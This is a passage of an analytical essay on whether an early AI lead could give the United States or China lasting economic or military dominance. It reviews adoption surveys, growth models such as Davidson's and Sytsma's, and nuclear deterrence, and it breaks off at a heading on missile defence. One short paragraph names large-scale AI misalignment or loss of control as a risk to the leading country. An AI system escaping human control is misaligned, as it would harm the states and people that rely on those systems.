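Surveys of AI use give very different numbers, mostly because they count different things. Microsoft estimates the share of people who used generative AI at least once during a half-year. CFR reports that Microsoft put the world figure at 16.3 per cent for the second half of 2025 and ranked the United States twenty-fourth, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. This measure counts a student who asked for help with one essay the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36 per cent of the population. Its methods differ from Microsoft's, so the two figures cannot be used to rank China against the United States.

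Surveys of firms are a closer test of Ding's theory. In autumn 2025, about 10 per cent of firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. When the bureau changed the question to cover use in any business function, the share rose to about 17 per cent. In late 2025 the European Central Bank asked more than 5,000 firms in the euro area how much they used AI. Of these, 27 per cent did not use it yet, 33 per cent used it infrequently, 31 per cent moderately and 7 per cent significantly. The gap between Europe's 71 per cent of users and America's 17 per cent does not show that Europe is far ahead, because the European figure includes occasional use and most firms in the American survey are very small. The European firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier, which supports Ding's theory.

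Chinese ministries publish adoption figures for large manufacturers, but they do not use the Census Bureau's question. Robots are easier to count. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000. Many of these machines repeat fixed movements and contain no AI, so the figure is a better measure of how ready Chinese factories are for AI than of how much they use it. Beijing's "AI+" plan aims for 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, which gives officials a reason to report success. The historian Victor Seow, who also took part in the debate with Drezner and colleagues, warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven and "prone to overstatement".

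Data on how governments use AI are even more limited. The US Government Accountability Office found that eleven federal agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier, but a small trial and a system for a whole department each count as one use. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models, with no independent measure of what they do.

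On this evidence, American offices may well use AI more intensively than Chinese ones, but Chinese factories are better prepared for it than American ones. Neither country clearly leads in adoption overall. AI also does not explain the recent rise in American productivity. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the rise had begun before generative AI could have affected it.

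### Adoption by armed forces

Armed forces have the same difficulty in turning inventions into power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adopting a major military innovation requires money and organisational change. It takes less money when the technology also has civilian uses. The organisational change is difficult because officers have to give up tasks, units and career paths they were trained to value. Rich powers keep their lead when an innovation is expensive but easy to fit into existing forces, but when it requires a great deal of reorganisation, an established power may fail where a newer one succeeds.

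Aircraft carriers show how a military's organisation and habits can keep it from making full use of a technology it pioneered. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many admirals saw carriers as support for battleships. The United States and Japan built their fleets around carriers and fought the major carrier battles of 1942.

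By Horowitz's reasoning, AI is cheap for armed forces to acquire, because companies have already paid to develop it for civilian customers. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to about three million military, civilian and contract staff. Opening the platform took little time, but changing who makes decisions, how units train and which officers win promotion will take much longer. The Chinese armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have fewer recent habits to unlearn but little experience for judging which changes work.

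### Would AGI be different?

CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, even though it might avoid these difficulties by doing the adopting itself. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS names five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, and each has limits.

The most obvious way AGI could make a country dominant is by speeding up its economic growth. But drug trials, building permits and power stations would still take time however much skilled work AGI did, and these delays would hold back the rest of the economy. AGI could also give a country influence over the world's information if most people got their answers from its models. That influence would last only while people trusted the answers, and governments that suspected manipulation could turn to open-weight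 models or ban the foreign ones.

New military capabilities face the organisational obstacles that Horowitz describes, and they do not remove a rival's nuclear weapons. The fourth mechanism, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, would more likely weaken the leader than strengthen it. A country that had put AGI into its power grid and armed forces would have the most to lose if it lost control of those systems. But a serious failure could also spread across borders and hurt both powers, which might leave their ranking unchanged.

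The last mechanism is political. Large job losses from AI could divide a country badly enough to offset its technological gains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could destroy half of all entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Losses on that scale have not happened so far. American employment in computer systems design and related services has fallen by 5 per cent since late 2022, while total employment has grown by about 2.5 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Opposition has come before most of the harm. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans wanted regulation of AI, and reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. A government with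 enough money could calm much of this anger by sharing the gains.

CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. If theft could work for the United States, it could work for China too, so the first country to reach AGI might not keep its advantage for long.

### Can a leader afford to stay ahead?

The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, think that money may decide the contest. They argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that empires seldom fall to an outside enemy and more often exhaust themselves defending what they hold, as Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) reports. AI makes this danger worse because it is expensive. Software companies could once copy a program for almost nothing, but frontier AI needs scarce chips,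 minerals, energy and capital. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, summarises its central claim, which is that a power can manage two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three.

Their main example is Britain. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to compete from an equal starting point. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it was introducing old-age pensions. After 1945, with government debt at about 249 per cent of output, Britain gave up its empire while building a welfare state.

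The constraint is real but looser than the essay suggests. Before 1914 Britain paid for both battleships and pensions by raising taxes on the rich, and it stayed ahead of Germany at sea. The two world wars damaged its finances far more than the naval race did. In the 1960s the United States paid for the Moon landings, the Vietnam War and Medicare at the same time, yet its debt fell relative to output. Inflation then rose, and in 1971 Washington stopped exchanging dollars for gold, but the country remained dominant.

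The essay also compares AI to the silver that supported Habsburg Spain, but this comparison supports Ding's argument more than the essay's. The Spanish crown controlled the world's richest silver mines and still defaulted on its debts repeatedly, while much of the silver went to foreign lenders and manufacturers.

American public finances are tighter now than in the 1960s. In 2024 the federal government spent about $881 billion on debt interest and $874 billion on defence, and the Congressional Budget Office put interest at about $970 billion for 2025. But hardly any of this debt paid for AI. Federal spending on AI research outside defence was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures. Private investors pay for most American AI, so Congress does not have to choose directly between data centres and pensions. The two still compete indirectly, because companies and the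 government borrow from many of the same lenders.

China has a different version of the problem, because its state and banks bear the cost of its AI more directly. But it has few allies to defend and a less generous welfare system, so it is further from attempting all three things at once.

The more immediate danger for America is a financial crash. Ferguson doubts whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of AI investment over five years, or up to $1.8 trillion a year, which is nearly three times what the four largest American spenders announced for 2026. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called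 AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Sales then look healthier than outside demand justifies, and trouble at one company spreads quickly to the others.

*Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (Ferguson, 2026) claims that a financial crisis "invariably" follows a feverish investment boom. The internet boom is a counterexample. Share prices collapsed after 2000, but the banks survived, and American companies went on to dominate the internet using cables that bankrupt firms had laid. An AI crash could leave less useful infrastructure behind, because chips go out of date within a few years. It would harm American power most if it spread to the banks and the government had to rescue them with borrowed money.

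In a short reply to the essay, the economist Andrew Watt rejects much of the argument about debt. He writes that debts in a state's own currency are a matter for prudent policy and "not a crushing burden". The real limits on such a state are its workers, energy and materials. This weakens the comparison with Britain, which needed dollars after 1945 and could not print them. But if the US government tried to pay for everything with new money while electricians and power stations were scarce, prices would rise and foreigners would have more reason to move away from the dollar.

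AI might also slow the rise in federal debt by making the economy grow faster. Suppose that the debt equals one year's output, the average interest rate is 3.5 per cent, output grows by 4 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, and the government runs a deficit of 3 per cent of output before interest. Because growth exceeds the interest rate by half a point, debt rises relative to output by about 2.5 percentage points a year instead of 3. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual American productivity growth over a decade. If so, the yearly rise would shrink to about 0.7 points. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, which would make almost no difference to the debt. Models have improved a great deal since both estimates, so his now looks too low.

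Even the higher estimate would not quite stop the debt from rising, and it assumes that interest rates do not change. A boom that made investors eager to borrow would probably push rates up. Tax revenue could also fall short, because the government raises most of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings. If AI replaced many workers, more income would go to company profits, which the government taxes more lightly. The country could then become much richer while its government remained short of money, unless Congress changed the taxes.

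## Could an early lead become permanent economic dominance?

An early lead in AI could turn into lasting economic dominance if growth kept accelerating and the leader stopped other countries from copying its technology. In some economic models, this happens within a few decades. How likely it is depends on numbers that nobody has measured, and most economists who have made forecasts expect AI to speed up growth far too little for this to happen.

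The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete domination of the world. The obvious way to get one is by military force, but in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how a country could get one through economic growth. The leading country's economy would grow so much faster than the others that it ended up producing more than 99 per cent of the world's output, without the country attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, calls the argument speculative and his conclusions tentative.

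### How the larger economy pulls away

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. American output is about eight times Britain's, and if both countries grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio will be the same in a century.

Davidson expects growth to behave differently after AGI, provided that machines can do physical work as well as office work. A country can already use its output to build more factories, but it cannot build the people to staff them. With AGI and good robots it could, so more output would buy more workers, who would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy expanded. He represents this with an equation for hyperbolic growth:

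Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, they don't trade with or copy from each other, and k is 1/1800.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Its yearly growth rate | Smaller bloc's output | Its yearly growth rate | Larger bloc's share |
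|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3.3% | 40 | 2.2% | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 6.7% | 60 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 33% | 100 | 5.6% | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 333% | 118 | 6.5% | 98% |

The larger bloc's share of output rises by only seven percentage points in the first 15 years, then to nearly 100% in the next 15. The equation gives the bloc infinite output in year 30, which is impossible, so the equation can describe an economy only until energy, land or something else runs short.

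The smaller bloc reaches an output of 60 in year 15, which is where the larger one began. It stays 15 years behind on the same path, but growth speeds up, so the same delay produces a much larger gap in output by the end. Davidson gives a similar calculation. An economy that is 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 per cent a year. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader becomes 128 times as large as its rival. His argument therefore depends on output doubling every couple of years, whereas in recent history it has taken about 30. He thinks the most advanced technology possible might allow output to double in weeks.

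### Trade, copying and precedent

Countries trade, so the relevant economy is the whole group of countries that trade freely with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and grow faster. Under the equation above, the US share would then fall from 25 per cent to less than 14 per cent in 15 years. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

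Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70 per cent, or China to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and it is no reason to expect AI to do as much for the leading country. An alliance could also hold a majority. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent of world output. They would lose their majority if Australia alone left, although South Korea and Taiwan, which he leaves out, would add two or three points.

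No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson answers that the break would hurt everyone. If all countries lost two-thirds of their output, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The loss would also be brief once economies were doubling every year, and the threat of leaving might win the leader a favourable trade deal. This argument holds only if each side loses a similar share of its output. If a bloc with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of it, while the others lost only half of theirs, the bloc's share would fall to 50 per cent.

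Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to other countries, the most convincing objection. Copying helped Japan, South Korea and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing to answer. Davidson thinks that even this graph made similar models much easier to reproduce. Foreign buyers can also take apart a robot or a phone to copy it.

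To prevent copying, a government would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. When an American company sells a new machine to a German one, both gain, but other German firms also learn how to build such machines. This doesn't hurt the seller, so it has no reason to refuse the sale. Washington would have to block many profitable deals, and American companies would complain that they were losing business to Chinese rivals. Many Americans would also dislike shutting out friendly democracies, especially if it made America poorer for a while.

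Copying is even harder to stop because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. AGI would give the United States an enormous supply of mental work, but American companies would earn most by combining it with these foreign resources, for example by having their AI systems teach workers in existing German factories to build robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

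Copying may be too slow, however, if growth is very fast. Suppose that followers need two years to learn how to make a new product. At 3 per cent annual growth, the leader's economy expands by about 6 per cent in that time. If its output doubles every six months, the economy grows to sixteen times its original size, and the copied product is probably obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer if AI systems did the research and few people knew the details. Followers would have their own AI to help them copy, but how much it helped would depend on how far it lagged behind the leader's AI and how fast the leader's AI was improving.

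A successful bloc would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 people with equal incomes can outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson finds two replies persuasive. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold the bloc together, and within a single country the government could stop any group from splitting off. The first reply seems weak for an American alliance. The United States produces about half the output of the bloc he describes, and its share would grow if it led in AI, so its allies would have good reason to fear being excluded next.

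Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips until it has shut authoritarian countries out of AGI. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to prevent copying.

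### Resources in space, and a single company

Davidson thinks a country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to seize the resources of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. Without new resources, the leader's technology would eventually reach its limits and other countries would catch up. But if the leader had claimed most of the available energy by then, it would stay ahead even after the others matched its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the resources in space, since the others would see the danger and might act to prevent it.

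One company could in theory outgrow the world too. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson values at about $400 trillion. No company could buy that much. But if it acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that could make more of themselves, kept its monopoly for nine more months, and doubled the stock every month, it would have $512 trillion. Davidson expects doubling to take about a year just after AGI, which would be far too slow. He later added that the right starting point is the end of an intelligence explosion in software, when the company's AI would be much better, and that this makes the scenario more plausible. He still thinks it unlikely, partly because the government would have strong security reasons to step in.

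### A model of two blocs

Davidson's equation leaves out the steps by which better AI makes a country richer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models those steps for two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its economic lead widens through self-reinforcing feedback despite anything the follower can realistically do to close it. Sytsma leaves open whether such an advantage would bring political or military control.

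He tracks four gaps between the blocs:

- technology (Δx), meaning how good their AI and other production methods are;
- deployment (Δz), meaning how much work AI does in their economies;
- hardware (Δh), meaning their capacity to run AI;
- capital per person (Δκ), meaning ordinary machines and buildings.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the follower. Zero means that they are equal, and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The income gap is

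Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, which he sets at 0.3. Suppose that the leader's technology is twice as good and that AI gives it twice as much effective labour per person. Both gaps are 0.69, so with equal capital the income gap is 0.7 × 1.39, or 0.97, which makes the leader 2.6 times as rich. Higher returns then lead to more investment, and once capital has fully adjusted, the leader is four times as rich.

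The gaps also affect one another. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, two equations govern them:

rate of change of Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

rate of change of Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

A negative λx means the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI even faster, as in an intelligence explosion. λz, which Sytsma always takes to be negative, sets how quickly the deployment gap closes. β measures how much a bloc improves its technology by using it, and ρ measures how strongly better technology promotes wider use.

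Even if both λs are negative, so that each gap would close by itself, the lead grows when

β·ρ > λx·λz

Sytsma's "development flywheel" example shows why. He sets β and ρ at 0.9 and both λs at −0.2, so each unit of technology gap can support a deployment gap of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 units. Learning from that extra use adds about 4 units a year to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.2. In the condition above, βρ is 0.81, far greater than the product of the λs, 0.04. In his "scaling wall" example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. Each unit of technology gap then supports a deployment gap of only 0.4 units, which adds 0.02 units a year to the technology gap while copying removes 0.25. The lead disappears because βρ is 0.005, less than the product of the λs, 0.0625.

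The flywheel resembles Ding's argument that countries rise by using a technology widely. But the flywheel needs extremely strong feedback. If the feedback parameter β is 0.9, a leader with 2.7 times as much effective labour per person as the follower would multiply its technology relative to the follower's by about 2.5 in a year through use alone. Sytsma says economists have no empirical precedent for the value of β or ρ.

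Hardware usually runs short before the flywheel gets far. The leader can then learn only from the AI it has the chips to run, and the gap widens if β·μ > λx·(λh + μ), where μ is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware and λh sets how quickly the hardware gap closes. In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and all three λs are −0.15. The lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, because 0.08 exceeds 0.0225, but not if it were scarce, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. If the leader doubled μ to 0.1, the scarce-hardware figures would become 0.02 and 0.0075, and the lead would grow. A chip shortage can therefore restrain a leader that invests moderately but protect one that invests enough. Sytsma compares a μ of 0.1 to wartime mobilisation, at about a tenth of national output. The $650 billion that the four largest American spenders announced for 2026 is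 about 2 per cent of American output.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The runs fell into eight groups, each combining a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with either quick or slow capital adjustment. In each group, 20 to 24 per cent of the runs converged. Between 39 and 62 per cent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower.

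A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. So in this model, whether a lead lasts depends much more on feedback than on the length of the head start.

Most of the extreme outcomes came from self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx), which was present in 1,942, or 96 per cent, of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove the remaining two. The runs with self-reinforcing progress took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others usually took longer.

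Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" represents measures that slow the leader's research and limit its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" represents measures, such as technical standards and limits on government purchases, that keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Follower's measures, at full strength | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing progress |
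|---|---|---|
| Denial: hundredfold gap prevented | 11.5% of cases | 92.8% of cases |
| Denial: average delay in the other cases | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Containment: hundredfold gap prevented | 0.8% of cases | 19.3% of cases |
| Containment: average delay in the other cases | 0.1 years | 1.3 years |

Strong denial worked better when it began earlier. When it began while the gap was still small, it prevented the extreme outcome in about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing progress. But the results in those cases are poor partly because the measures he chose are small. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.5, so the feedback survives in most cases. The figure of 92.8 per cent comes from only about 80 runs. The simulations also test only a follower's attempts to hold back the leader, so they don't cover American chip controls, which aim to do the reverse.

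These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma wanted to explore what could happen rather than forecast it, so he drew the values uniformly, which treats every number in a range as equally likely. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of it is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the other 1,500. The gap appeared in 51 per cent of all runs, but someone who put the chance of a positive λx at one in five, and accepted everything else, would expect it about 20 per cent of the time.

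The top of that range is partly guesswork. To reach 0.5, Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it. He also assumed that only the leader has automated its research. That last assumption is doubtful when the follower is a few months behind, because both blocs could then have an intelligence explosion, which need not widen the gap between them.

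Sytsma makes other assumptions that favour the leader. He assumes that it starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. In reality, the United States leads in models and chips, while China has more industrial robots and a larger manufacturing industry. He also assumes that the follower catches up at the same rate however far behind it falls. If that rate rose with the gap, he notes, the lead could become very large but would stop growing. Finally, he assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under human control. When he relaxes the labour assumption in an appendix, a decisive advantage remains possible, though growing use of AI adds less to income while people still do much of the work.

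### Would growth accelerate enough?

Most of Sytsma's extreme outcomes depend on AI research speeding itself up. That speed-up is difficult to measure, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the available estimates. If those estimates held after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The review finds that the gains from automating research are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching that level.

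Research could still slow down for lack of another input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out two requirements. AI must become more capable, or the tasks that only people can do will hold up the work. It must also need less computing power to run, or a fixed stock of chips will support only a fixed number of automated researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that experiments and training need compute and data, which cleverer researchers may not be able to replace. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that better software alone could sustain the acceleration at about 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and 80 per cent for higher chip production alone. Chip factories take years to build, so the two likelier routes would give followers more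 time to respond.

Faster AI research would still have to make the whole economy grow faster. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. They calculate that if the computing needed to replace one worker costs about $15,000, an economy that invests a fifth of its output would exceed that rate even without better technology. Western countries have often saved a fifth of their output. The $15,000 figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a human brain does, and the calculation assumes that AI can do whatever the worker did. After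 weighing nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even and warn against confidence in either direction.

A newer model produces explosive growth with much less automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback: progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research. In the simulation, growth explodes within six years with full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation spreads quickly enough.

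Economists who doubt this emphasise the tasks machines still cannot do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links". Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If it is below one, every task is essential, and unlimited output from some tasks does not make total output unlimited. In their example, AI does all cognitive work, about a third of the economy by value, with infinite productivity. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, total output would rise by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

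These figures hold everything else fixed, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with automation continuing. If AI follows the past pattern of American business, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". If they halve the automation rate from ChatGPT's answers, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls greatly.

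Both sides therefore accept that growth can explode once machines do everything, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come late because AI has to automate the vast majority of weak links first. Software research is the work AI is closest to automating, and physical work such as rewiring an old building is much further off. Better evidence about robots would probably do more to settle the dispute than further AI progress in mathematics or programming.

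Most economists side with the doubters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. On average, the economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, with an 80 per cent chance that it would fall between 1 and 7 per cent. They cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. The lack of precedent carries less weight here, because no country has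 ever had machines that could replace most workers.

On Davidson's argument, a leading economy would reach 99 per cent of world output only if growth were far above anything the surveyed economists expect. At a steady 3.5 per cent, an economy 14 years ahead of its rival would be about 1.6 times as large, close to the 1.5 times it started with. At 10 per cent it would be 3.8 times as large, a commanding lead but still well short of that share.

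If some essential tasks always need people, a lead in AI might become less valuable over time. In that version of Jones and Tonetti's model, machines eventually produce so much that their output becomes very cheap, and capital's share of income falls towards zero. Nearly all income then goes to the people who do those tasks, most of whom would live outside the leading country.

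## Could AI let one state overpower nuclear-armed rivals?

A lead in AI would probably not let one state disarm another large nuclear power, because the attacker would have to destroy or block almost every weapon at once, with no chance to rehearse. But it could let that state win smaller wars over things its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange to keep. Disarming a rival is most plausible if AI improves so quickly that the rival has no time to protect its forces.

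### The idea of a decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate the world. He thought that whether one AI project could gain such a lead depended mainly on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. If that took decades, several projects would probably get there at around the same time, but if it took days, a project a few months ahead would have no competitors.

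Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a lead of months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, and that the military advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". He expected better sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, tiny drones to disable them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine".

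In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang distinguished two advantages AI could give a state. The first is "subnuclear dominance", which would let it subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. The second is a "strategic monopoly", which would let it defeat their nuclear weapons too, leaving them at its mercy.

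*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition of decisive strategic advantage, in which the state must also be able to keep its position indefinitely. The definition comes from a manuscript, forthcoming at the time, in which Coates concludes that technical conditions make such an advantage unlikely. Patell and Guest explain that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding conditions to hold. The political scientist James Fearon has published a full argument for a similar conclusion, as have the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani.

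### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the prize. Even the extreme economic lead that Davidson and Sytsma describe would therefore not be enough to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

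This protection depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with unacceptable damage. Enough weapons have to survive, the launch order has to reach their crews, and the weapons have to get past the attacker's defences. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani said that the United States divides its weapons among submarines, bombers and underground silos, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks and Britain relies on submarines alone. AI might help an attacker destroy all the weapons in what strategists call a splendid first strike, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

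### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites, and detect patterns that human analysts miss. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that dense networks of satellites could occasionally spot submarines, and underwater drones could then follow them.

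The limits on finding submarines are mostly physical. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Most underwater drones cannot travel far or communicate secretly over long distances. The defender can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarine noise as decoys, or keep its submarines in home waters, where its navy can protect them.

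Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick forecasts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast depends on assumptions about the pace of research, and AI might fit several decades of research into those 20 years. Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

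Missile trucks are easier for AI to find. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at recognising objects in images. Better recognition would shrink the area an attacker had to search and bombard. But the trucks would be deep inside enemy territory, and the attacker would need to know where all of them were at the same moment and hit them before they moved.

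Crews of mobile missile launchers have often hidden by driving at night or under cloud, but this does not work against radar satellites. Tunnels, netting and decoys remain useful, and the defender can use them without advanced AI. If a state with 100 launchers builds 900 convincing decoys, the attacker has to destroy all 1,000 vehicles or be sure which are real.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining the data from all these sensors may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy does not go that far, and his caution seems right. Even when a problem is too hard to solve exactly in every case, a computer can still give good answers in most cases, although a first strike needs the right answer in nearly all of them.

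### Shooting down the missiles

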